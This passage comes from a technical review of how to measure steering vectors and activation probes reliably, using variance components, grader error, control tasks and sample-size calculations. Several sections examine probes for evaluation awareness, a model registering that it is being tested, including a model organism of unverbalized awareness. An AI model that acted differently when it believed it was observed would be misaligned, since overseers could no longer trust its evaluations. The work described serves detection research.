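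A model's training method can also affect steering. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) used seven training methods and two base models to train small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They built a steering vector from the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's, then steered the trained model on unrelated prompts. One language model read the replies and guessed the quirk, and another rated the guess from 1 to 5. The rating measures whether steering reveals the quirk, so it isn't a steerability score.

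The researchers adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, steering revealed the quirk much better in some versions than in others, and the ranking of the training methods differed between quirks. A conclusion from testing steering on one trained version might therefore not hold for another with the same behaviour.

### Steering strength as a dose

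Steering strength is a fixed facet, similar to the dose of a drug. Averaging over strengths would be like averaging a drug's effect over ineffective and toxic doses, so it is better to report the whole curve of effect against strength.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, measured the side effects of strong steering. GPT-4.1-mini gave each reply three grades from 0 to 4, for expressing the target concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, greater strength tended to raise the concept grade, but beyond some point it noticeably lowered the other two. The researchers combined the three grades using the harmonic mean, which a single low grade pulls down more than it does the ordinary average (grades of 4, 4 and 1 give 2 rather than 3). This combined score peaked at moderate strength, so a study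 that graded only the concept would choose too high a strength.

Xu and colleagues estimated the right steering strength for each concept from five validation questions, so a different five could easily have led to a different choice.

Changing the steering strength won't help if the vector has no effect on the target. The same study defined concepts at three levels of detail, from a general aim such as "increase redundancy" to an exact marker such as including "(i.e.,". For language features in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, difference-of-means steering raised the average concept score from 1.16 to 3.12 for the general aims. For the exact markers, the score was 0.14 with and without steering.

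Comparisons at one dose can also mislead. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six models both in ordinary chat and inside an agent, where the model works through a task with tools over several turns. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the steering effect in the agent to the effect in chat was 0.07 at one dose and 1.11 at another. For one Qwen2.5-7B vector, it ranged from 0.84 to 10.05. In all five cases that Pinto could score, steering was stronger in the agent than in chat at some doses and weaker at others.

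The ratio changes with dose because the effect follows an S-shaped curve. If the agent's curve starts to rise at a lower dose, the ratio is large at that dose, then approaches 1 as both curves level off. Pinto compares the midpoints of the fitted curves, which are the doses that give half of the full effect. The Qwen vector reached its midpoint at a strength of 20.6 in the agent and 33.0 in chat, so the agent setting required 63% of the chat dose. For Llama, the agent setting required a 21% higher dose than chat, but this difference is less certain because its interval included zero in a secondary analysis that left out the highest doses.

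Fitted curves can mislead when a response rises and then collapses. In one OLMo model, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at dose 30, then fell to about zero at dose 43 as the text became incoherent. The fit placed the midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat, which suggested that the agent needed over twice the dose. But the agent's response first reached one half at a slightly lower dose than the chat response did. Pinto excluded this case. Similarly, a near-zero slope over a fixed range of strengths can mean either that the vector had no effect or that its effect rose and then collapsed.

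### Temperature and repeated generations

With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can read the logits directly and get the same answer every time, but freely written replies usually involve chance. The model divides its logits by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and samples the next token from them. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 88% at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the more likely token.

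Temperature changes what a steering experiment can detect. Suppose the first word of a response begins either a refusal or an answer, and steering raises the probability of a refusal from 30% to 45%. At temperature 1, the model will refuse noticeably more often, but greedy decoding will show no change because an answer is still more likely. If steering instead raises the probability from 49% to 51%, greedy decoding will turn every answer into a refusal. Temperature is therefore a fixed facet, like strength, while repeated generations at one temperature are levels of a random facet.

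Researchers can't reliably identify anti-steerable inputs from single replies. If steering raises the chance of a behaviour from 40% to 70% on every input, no input is truly anti-steerable. But a researcher who samples one reply with steering and one without will see the behaviour only in the unsteered reply on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of inputs, which will look anti-steerable. With ten replies of each kind, about 5% of inputs still look anti-steerable. This problem doesn't affect the shares of anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues found, because those shares come from logits rather than sampled replies.

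Greedy decoding, which Pinto used, avoids random draws but gives only one of the many replies that the model might have written. Szablewski and colleagues instead sampled at temperature 1 and repeated the whole procedure 16 times for each model. Every replication had six steered and six unsteered replies to each of 20 prompts, which makes 1,920 steered replies in all. Five runs of the guessing model read each replication's replies, and three runs of the grader rated each guess. The design is nested, because each guess belongs to one replication and each rating to one guess. The variance of the average rating is therefore

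σ²(replication)/16 + σ²(guess)/80 + σ²(rating)/240

The researchers calculated their confidence intervals with a nested analysis of variance, so the intervals account for all three sources of variation, but not for variation across steering vectors or prompts, which stayed the same in every replication. Giving the guessing model only half of the replies produced very similar scores at the layer the researchers checked, which suggests that six replies per prompt were more than enough for this purpose.

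None of the steering studies discussed here reports the variance from repeated generations separately from the variance due to inputs, vectors and graders. Szablewski and colleagues had suitable data to do part of this, but their replication component applies to a batch of 240 replies read together and can't easily be converted into the variance of a single reply.

### Graders

Most studies of freely written text use one language model as the grader. Xu and colleagues did so and acknowledge that such a grader can be biased and sensitive to its prompt.

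Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied generalizability theory to this kind of grading, though the study did not involve steering. In one part, which used the AILuminate safety benchmark, three language models judged each of 141 replies from four chat models as safe or unsafe, under several prompt wordings and temperatures and with repeated calls. Here are the largest contributions to the variance of the average rating.

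| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items | 20.8% |
| Items × judges | 16.7% |
| Prompts × judges | 12.4% |

The three sources that involve the judge added up to 73%, and this total stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature was negligible. Repeated calls also contributed less than 0.5%, but only because their noise averages out over so many ratings. In the rating of a single reply, that noise was one of the larger components.

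Messing then calculated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five prompts and three judges eight times each would cost 120 times as much as using one judge and one prompt, but would reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

Adding more items can't make up for having only one judge. In another part of the study, language models chose between pairs of chatbot replies. With 100 pairs, a 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over the whole panel of judges and prompts reasonably often. With 2,000 pairs, it contained that average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one judge's verdict.

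These percentages don't transfer directly to steering. The temperatures and repeated calls applied to the judges, which rated existing replies, so the negligible effect of temperature isn't evidence about sampling from a steered model. Steering studies also usually report the difference between the scores of steered and unsteered replies. If one grader gives them 7 and 3 and a stricter one gives 5 and 1, the effect is 4 in both cases, because the difference in strictness cancels out. Subtracting the scores would remove most of the largest component in Messing's table.

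Disagreement between graders about the effect of steering doesn't cancel. A grader that penalizes incoherent text might give the steered reply 5 and the unsteered one 3, halving the effect. Such disagreement seems most likely when steering damages the text, as it did in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy experiment.

### A variance model for steering studies

All of these sources fit into one model. Take a single language model, behaviour, layer, strength and temperature. For input i and vector v, let the model write several steered replies, and pair each with a fresh unsteered reply to the same input. Each vector comes from a separate set of training examples. Let r stand for one such pair of replies and j for a grader that scores both. The difference between the two scores is

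Dᵢᵥᵣⱼ = δ + νᵢ + νᵥ + νⱼ + νᵢᵥ + νᵢⱼ + νᵥⱼ + νᵢᵥⱼ + νᵣ + νᵣⱼ

Here δ is the average steering effect. The input effect νᵢ, the vector effect νᵥ and their interaction νᵢᵥ correspond to the terms (gᵢ − ḡ)·μ, ḡ·e and (gᵢ − ḡ)·e in the formula for sᵢ. The grader effect νⱼ is how much larger or smaller grader j judges the steering effect to be overall, and νᵢⱼ, νᵥⱼ and νᵢᵥⱼ are disagreements between graders over particular inputs, vectors and input-vector pairs. Replies are nested in inputs and vectors, so νᵣ is the random variation from generating one pair of replies. The residual νᵣⱼ includes the grader's own randomness.

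Averaging over nᵢ inputs, nᵥ vectors, nᵣ pairs of replies per input and vector, and nⱼ graders gives an estimate of δ with variance

σ²(i)/nᵢ + σ²(v)/nᵥ + σ²(j)/nⱼ + σ²(iv)/(nᵢnᵥ) + σ²(ij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(vj)/(nᵥnⱼ) + σ²(ivj)/(nᵢnᵥnⱼ) + σ²(r)/(nᵢnᵥnᵣ) + σ²(rj)/(nᵢnᵥnᵣnⱼ)

To estimate every component separately, a G-study needs at least two levels of each facet, including two vectors from separate training examples.

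Suppose graders score replies from 1 to 10 and the variance components are 4 for inputs, 4 for replies, 0.25 each for vectors and graders, 0.1 for vectors × graders, and 1 for each of the other four. A typical study has one vector, one grader and 100 inputs, with one pair of replies per input. The variance of its estimated mean effect is 0.72, so the standard error is 0.85 points. A researcher who calculated the standard error from the spread over the 100 inputs would get √(12/100) = 0.35, because that spread doesn't include effects of the vector and the grader that are the same for every input.

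If the aim is to find out which inputs are anti-steerable, inputs become the object of measurement. The reliability of their ranking is

Eρ² = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(iv)/nᵥ + σ²(ij)/nⱼ + σ²(ivj)/(nᵥnⱼ) + σ²(r)/(nᵥnᵣ) + σ²(rj)/(nᵥnᵣnⱼ))

In the example, this is 4/12 = 0.33. Generating ten pairs of replies per input instead of one would raise it to 0.53 but lower the standard error of the average effect only from 0.85 to 0.82.

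## When a repeatable vector measures the wrong thing

A reliability coefficient treats whatever repeats across the examples as signal, whether or not it is related to the concept. Said and colleagues found a clear example of this in their pleased and annoyed messages. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, with activations averaged over all tokens, the direction at layer 2 had a split-half agreement of 0.943 on the topics used to choose a layer, but it also had an overlap of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

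They built the length direction by first averaging the two activations in each pair to cancel out the contrast between pleased and annoyed. They then subtracted the mean for pairs with few words from the mean for pairs with many. The overlap is the absolute cosine between this direction and the sentiment direction.

Averaging over tokens is a likely cause. In many language models, the first token's activation is far larger than the others. If it is M and the rest are negligible, a message of 20 tokens averages M/20 and one of 25 tokens averages M/25, so the averages differ by M/100. If annoyed messages tend to be longer, the sentiment and length directions will both point along M in every half of the data.

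Said and colleagues rejected every layer with an overlap of 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer for this combination. With a cut-off of 0.20, layer 32 qualified, and its agreement on the evaluation topics was 0.385. Moving the cut-off between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of their 24 combinations of model, language and token choice. A direction that passes this check could still represent another feature of the text, such as punctuation.

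### Surface cues in the scoring data

The data that researchers use to score a probe can also contain misleading cues. Noël took the 400 prompts behind the published evaluation-awareness scores and trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a prompt but not their order, to tell the test prompts from the ordinary requests. Its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.993, compared with 0.515 when he shuffled the labels and 0.595 when he used only prompt length. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked the tests, which are all multiple-choice questions, while "write" and "message" marked the requests.

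A high AUROC on these prompts is weak evidence that a probe detects evaluation awareness, because a probe that detected multiple-choice questions would do just as well. This doesn't show that the probes rely on wording. Noël also warns against comparing the probes' scores with the classifier's, because only the classifier learned from these prompts' labels.

Even a random direction separates such prompts to some extent. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Σ the covariance within each class. For a random direction u of length 1 in D dimensions, (δ·u)² averages |δ|²/D, and the variance of the projections averages tr Σ/D. D cancels out of the ratio, so

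d′² ≈ |δ|²/tr Σ

where d′ is the discriminability index from earlier. From the measured values, Noël predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and he observed 0.599. Searching over layers for the highest score raises it further.

A probe can still detect more than surface cues, and researchers can test this with data in which the cues mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that identify which capabilities a user's query calls for. It reports that on 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were 79% accurate and three text-only classifiers were about 62% accurate.

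### Benchmark format and evaluation context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of a prompt from its purpose. The design crosses two formats (benchmark and casual) with two contexts (evaluation and deployment):

- The benchmark-style tests are questions from three standard benchmarks.
- The casual requests are the first messages of real conversations with chatbots.
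- The benchmark-style requests are casual requests that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice or structured word problems.
- The casual tests are opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark-style tests and casual requests, as most earlier work does, and a paired probe on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

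| Probe | Benchmark-style tests | Casual tests | Casual requests | Benchmark-style requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups in the probe's training data. Formality can't explain it either, because the probe still classified nearly all the requests as deployment after they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark template.

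It is less clear that the paired probe learned to detect evaluation. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise lines from MuTual, which don't obviously look like a test. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. The 94.5% also depends on a debatable label, because a model might reasonably treat a multiple-choice question as a test even if it began as a user's request. Still, the standard probe marks these requests as tests and misses casually written tests, so it can't be called a detector of evaluation context.

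### Control tasks

A 2×2 design requires the researcher to guess the misleading cue in advance. Control tasks instead measure how well a probe can score when there is nothing relevant to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Such a probe might only memorise the usual label for each word. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

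Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

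*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this construction because the control task always gives a word the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In the real task, a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control resembles the real task less than it seems to.

Researchers can design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The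 real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they detected more than position.

### Scrambling a direction

A difference of means isn't trained on the scoring data, so its ability to memorise is not the concern. Noël therefore scrambles the labels in the contrast pairs that produce the direction. For each pair, a virtual coin toss decides whether the positive and negative members swap places:

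v(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

To make a scrambled direction, the researcher keeps the same texts, layers and formula but tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. With many pairs, the concept's contribution nearly cancels out. The researcher scores the scrambled direction exactly as the real one, including any search over layers, then repeats the process with new coin tosses. The average of the scrambled directions' scores is called the floor, and the standard deviation of those scores indicates how far above the floor a real score should be.

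The earlier toy example had pair differences of (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −4), and the real direction had an AUROC of 0.89. Swapping the third pair gives (1, 2.67), whose AUROC is 0.67. Swapping the second pair gives (1, 0), which is the original direction at a third of its length, so its AUROC is still 0.89. With only three pairs, scrambling often leaves much of the direction intact. Noël used 204 pairs and 200 sets of coin tosses.

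Noël applied this control to Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code contains two ways of presenting the prompt and no record of which one produced the scores, so Noël calculated a floor for both. Across the eight combinations of model and presentation, the floor was 70% to 116% of the published score. The smallest model's published score was 0.211. Its floor was 0.148 with the first presentation and 0.206 with the second, so the score was 2.07 standard deviations above the first floor and 0.18 above the second. One model scored at least two standard deviations above its floor with the first presentation, and two other models did with the second, but none did with both.

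The score can't reliably distinguish a real direction from a scrambled one, because the scoring prompts are very easy to separate and taking the maximum over layers inflates scores. These results therefore don't show that the directions contain no information about evaluation. Noël found something similar with refusal. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, only three scores were two standard deviations above the floor, but the refusal scores were close to the maximum possible, which leaves little room for a real direction to beat a scrambled one.

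The result depends on the choice of control. When Noël tested his own directions in seven models, six models scored below the random-vector floor, but only three scored below the scrambled-label floor. He prefers scrambled labels partly because the higher random-vector floor makes it easier to dismiss a real direction.

Steering experiments also need control directions, and even a random vector may have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a random vector lowered the rate of the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The probe's direction had much larger effects, but one random vector isn't enough to estimate how much the effects of random vectors vary.

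### Reliable differences from the floor

Noël corrected each score for the floor by subtracting the floor and dividing by the floor's standard deviation. Across seven models, this raised the models' share of the variance from 4.6% to 23.8% and Eρ² from 0.123 to 0.484.

The differences between models were now much more reliable, but the four Qwen2.5 models had average corrected scores of 0.85, 0.68, −0.36 and −0.28. None was close to two standard deviations above the floor, and two were below it. Much of the reliable difference was in how far a model's directions fell short of content-free ones. Noël calls this "a stable property of the wrong thing". Reporting only the increase in Eρ² would make the measurement look better without adding any evidence that it measures evaluation awareness.

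Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, found a similar gap in attention heads. A head's output at a token is a weighted sum of vectors, one from that token and one from each earlier token. They measured the cosine between the output and the token's own vector, since a high cosine might mean that the part of the output along that vector is redundant. The cosine's split-half reliability across heads was above 0.99 in three models. But in nine models, 48% to 63% of the alignment also appeared when they used an earlier token's vector instead. The cosine also didn't consistently predict the change in the model's loss when they removed the aligned part. The rank correlation between the two was 0.46 in GPT-2 and −0.03 in Pythia-410M.

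### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a successful steering experiment can't be evidence that a vector represents its concept, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect. Researchers often cite such experiments as evidence of this.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to the activation at the steered layer. For small strengths, steering with v changes the logits by about λJv. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect, so Jv₀ = 0. Then

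J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ point in different directions but change the logits equally. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives the same logits, so no test of the model's outputs can identify v as the vector that represents the concept.

The algebra is correct, but it requires such a v₀ to exist. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every dimension of the activation. Vocabularies are much larger than activations, so J's shape doesn't guarantee that any direction has no effect. J also changes with the input, and v₀ would have to have no effect whatever the input. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to their finding that activations in Llama-3.1-8B vary mainly along about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But the later layers might respond to a push along a dimension that rarely varies, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't check this directly.

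#### Orthogonal perturbations

Their main experiment used two models and five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. They built each steering vector from 50 contrast pairs, added a random vector at right angles to it, and had classifiers rate the steered text for the trait. The average rating changed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they had set as the limit for a negligible change.

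We should expect this even if a single direction controlled the trait, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to that direction and barely changes v's component along it. The experiment supports the claim that other vectors have the same effect on the trait as v, but it can't show that the model has many separate directions for formality.

The raw logits don't support the stronger claim of identical outputs. When the added vector was as long as v, it moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as v did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was 27% to 53% smaller than the gap between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. But adding the vector moves v by a distance of |v|, while a random vector is about √2|v| away from v, so the shift would be about 29% smaller even if the logits responded equally to every direction. The reductions for Qwen,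 27% to 33%, are close to this figure.

#### Other extraction methods

They also compared the difference of means with a first principal component. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the ratings of the steered text differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the ratings differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

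Similar ratings are informative only if both vectors change the text substantially, because two vectors with no effect would also get similar ratings. The sentiment result is odd. A principal component's sign is arbitrary, and reversing this one would raise its cosine with the difference of means to 0.54. If steering is roughly linear, reversing the component would also reverse its effect, so the version more similar to the difference of means would steer the opposite way.

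In a further test on different kinds of prompts, adding an orthogonal vector changed some truthfulness and agreeableness ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier ratings, but more variable ratings would increase the standard deviation and so tend to reduce the standardised difference.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the title. Different vectors can have nearly the same effect on one trait, as Braun and colleagues also found with their seven prompt types. The difference of means is still well defined, because researchers calculate it from activations rather than infer it from behaviour. But a steering test can't show which part of it produces the effect.

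### Steering without the concept

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) identified that part in one case. They built vectors from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in social situations as taboo, normal or expected, using A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. A vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now means "expected", but a vector for the letter C should still favour C.

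Under the original letter assignment, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the effect on the original letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the effect on the intended meaning was −0.97 to 2.18. A study that tested only the original assignment would have reported strong control over social judgements. On a dataset of good, acceptable and bad actions, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter under all five other assignments.

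Gao and colleagues then split each NormBank vector into two perpendicular parts. The first part lay along the few directions that most affect the choice between letters. It made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and had 96.3% of the full vector's effect on the original letters. The second part made up the remaining 84.6% and had 1.0% of the effect.

Two vectors with a high cosine don't necessarily have similar effects. The remainder alone has a cosine of √0.846 = 0.92 with the full vector, but almost none of the full vector's effect on the letters.

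Failing to steer also doesn't prove that a vector is meaningless. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, and estimated the direction that most raises the probability of writing each concept's name. The median cosine between the two was 0.02 in one model and 0.01 in another, and steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch, in which directions that detect a concept suppress it when used for steering.

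Gangloff's vectors reflected how closely related two concepts are, but not which one includes the other. Word statistics from the same texts reflected this closeness at least as well, and after he removed what those statistics explained, the vectors no longer reflected it at all.

### Testing validity alongside reliability

A reliability study needs controls that run through the same pipeline as the real direction. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used criteria fixed in advance. A probe had to reach an AUROC of 0.65 at some layer and beat a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt, as well as probes trained on shuffled labels. Before the first layer, the last token's activation contains nothing specific to the question, so a probe on that activation had to score between 0.40 and 0.60. One case scored 0.634 on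 this check, so the researchers dropped it.

Agreement between methods is useful only if the methods have different weaknesses. A difference of means and a logistic regression trained on the same Yoruba messages could both pick up sentence length. A high Mahalanobis cosine, which means that two probes give similar scores, would then show only that they share the error. Changing the type of measurement is a stronger test. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors to both multiple-choice and open-ended questions in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vectors had a large effect on the multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in free text, while the sycophancy vectors did the reverse.

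A probe's reading of steered text is also a weak check on whether steering with the same vector worked. In Gangloff's experiments, steering raised the vector's reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model judge detected almost no change in the text. The judge did detect the change when one sentence about the concept was added to a text, which raised the reading by 0.15 standard deviations.

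Testing a direction on new data shows whether it depends on the peculiarities of one dataset. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports how well ten probes predicted whether a model would produce a marker that stands for unstated awareness of being tested. Across four benchmarks, the directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56, and the best trained probe had a median of 0.661. One of the contrastive directions scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median across all four was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

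## How many prompts, examples and models a study needs

The number of prompts or examples a study needs depends on its variance components, which differ too much between studies for one number to suit them all. Wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance when Messing had language models judge the safety of replies, but it determined how models ranked in Noël's probe study. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) originally recommended fixed numbers of runs for checking which brands chatbots recommend. Żatuchin withdrew those numbers because they were based on synthetic data, and the corrected method uses a pilot study to set the number of runs.

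### From a pilot to a design

Before the pilot, the researcher decides which wordings count as the same measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial on using language models as raters. It advises fixing the scoring rules, varying only features that shouldn't matter, and having two experts check that the versions are equivalent. A wording that adds a criterion measures something different and inflates the error estimate, while wordings that are nearly identical make the estimate too low. For an evaluation-awareness probe, every evaluation framing would have to announce a test, but the framings could differ in length, tone and who is watching.

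The pilot crosses these wordings with the other facets. Estimating a facet's variance requires at least two levels, but Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. In the tutorial's simulated data, which had only four wordings, the variance component for overall differences between wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. If the pilot samples replies, the researcher should check that repeated calls produce new ones. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a server had returned stored copies for 99.8% of repeats, which made the random variation look like zero.

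The researcher then estimates the components and calculates the reliability of each affordable design. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core* demonstrates this in R, with one function for the components and another for the projections. With a single facet, the arithmetic is short. A reliability of R allows an error variance of at most (1 − R)/R times the variance of the objects, so the number of levels needed is

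n = R/(1 − R) × σ²(error)/σ²(object)

The first factor is 4 for a reliability of 0.80 and 9 for 0.90. In one of Żatuchin's datasets, with 250 questions, the error variance was 0.080 and the object variance was 0.414. A reliability of 0.80 therefore requires n = 4 × 0.080/0.414 = 0.77, so one run per question is enough.

The final study should use new wordings and estimate the variance components again. If a researcher chose a design because its pilot results looked good, it will tend to do worse in the final study, for the same reason that a layer's score is inflated when it is picked as the best of many.

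### Wrappers and items for ranking models

For k wrappers and n blocks of items, Noël uses the formula

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn))

Here σ²(m) is how much the models differ when averaged over all wrappers and items. σ²(mw) is large if the models' relative scores depend on the wrapper, and only more wrappers can reduce its effect. Likewise, σ²(mi) is large if the relative scores depend on the item, and only more items can reduce its effect. The residual σ²(res) covers variation specific to particular combinations of model, wrapper and item, so adding either wrappers or items reduces its effect.

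Noël used four blocks of 100 prompts. He projects that with one wrapper, unlimited items would raise Eρ² only from 0.018 to 0.021. With unlimited wrappers and the items he used, he projects that it would be 0.541.

These projections imply that if σ²(m) is 1, σ²(mi) is about 3.4, σ²(mw) about 46 and σ²(res) about 32. An Eρ² of 0.80 allows a total error of 0.25, but with four blocks the item term alone is 3.4/4 = 0.85, which is why Noël finds that no number of wrappers is enough. Even with unlimited items, a study would need 46/0.25 = 184 wrappers, and with 40 blocks (4,000 prompts) it would need about 280. The four models' average scores span only 0.023, so few researchers would run a study this large to rank them.

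Noël also gives a much lower figure of about nine wrappers, but it applies only if the models differ as much as Manek's published scores imply. Those scores span 0.102, or 4.4 times as much, so the model variance would be about 20 times as large. The wrapper component would then be 46/20 = 2.3 times the model variance, and 2.3/0.25 is about 9 if item error is negligible. The assumed spread is generous because Manek used one contrast set, so the published scores also reflect differences in how the models respond to that set. The OLMo-2 models better support a figure of this size, because their measured components give ten wrappers. However, treating the two framings as separate facets raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings.

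Costs also matter. Each scoring prompt has to pass through a model only once, because the researcher can project its saved activations onto any number of directions. Suppose that a wrapper costs c_w, a block costs c_i and the residual term is small. For a given budget, the error is lowest when

k/n = √(σ²(mw)c_i / (σ²(mi)c_w))

With equal costs and Noël's components, this gives about 3.7 wrappers per block.

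Changing the instrument may take fewer resources than repeating the measurement. When Anand had language models grade chatbots on identical prompts, replacing a generic scoring method with the benchmark's own method cut the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.80 from 18 to 3. Matching a probe's framings for tone and length might similarly reduce the number of wrappers a study needs.

### Framings for a stable direction

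Getting a stable direction takes far fewer framings than ranking those four models. The following projection is a calculation from Noël's published variance shares, not a result that he reports. Of the variance in his directions, 27.3% was common to all wrappers, 39.9% came from the evaluation framing and 31.5% from the deployment framing, which leaves about 1.3%. For a direction averaged over a evaluation framings and b deployment framings, the reliability is

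r = 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.399/a + 0.315/b + 0.013/(ab))

This is the expected cosine between two such directions computed from separate sets of framings. Its square root is the expected cosine between one such direction and the average direction over all framings of this kind.

| Framings per side | Reliability | Cosine with the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
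| 6 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Ten evaluation framings and ten deployment framings give a reliability of 0.79, and reaching 0.80 takes eleven of each. A study needs several framings of both kinds. With one deployment framing, even unlimited evaluation framings can't raise the reliability above 0.273/(0.273 + 0.315) = 0.46.

A study with 11 evaluation framings and 11 deployment framings needs to run only 22 framings to get the mean direction across all 121 pairs. Each pair's direction is the average activation under the evaluation framing minus the average under the deployment framing, so the mean of all 121 directions equals the mean of the 11 evaluation averages minus the mean of the 11 deployment averages. Each framing also needs few tasks, because in this design a single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set. The computing requirements are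 modest. Noël's main experiments on ten models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

The shares come from only 12 framings by one author, so another set might require many more or fewer.

### Pairs of examples

The number of examples matters more when each pair has its own content, as in most contrast sets. Suppose that a pilot gives an average cosine of r between halves of n pairs each. To reach an expected cosine of R between two independent full samples, the researcher needs

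N = n × R/(1 − R) × (1 − r)/r

pairs. With 40 pilot pairs and a split-half cosine of 0.40, this is 20 × 4 × 1.5 = 120 pairs for 0.80 and 270 for 0.90. If the true split-half cosine were 0.20, a reliability of 0.80 would take 320 pairs, so a small pilot can badly misjudge the number.

Pairs that share topics need a separate calculation. In the earlier example with 24 topics, the signal was 1, the topic variance 12 and the variance within topics 24. For a reliability of 0.80, the error can't exceed 0.25. With four pairs per topic, the error is (12 + 24/4)/m for m topics, so the study needs 72 topics and 288 pairs. With one pair per topic, the error is 36/m, so it needs 144 topics but only 144 pairs. Which design takes less work depends on how hard it is to add a topic compared with a pair.

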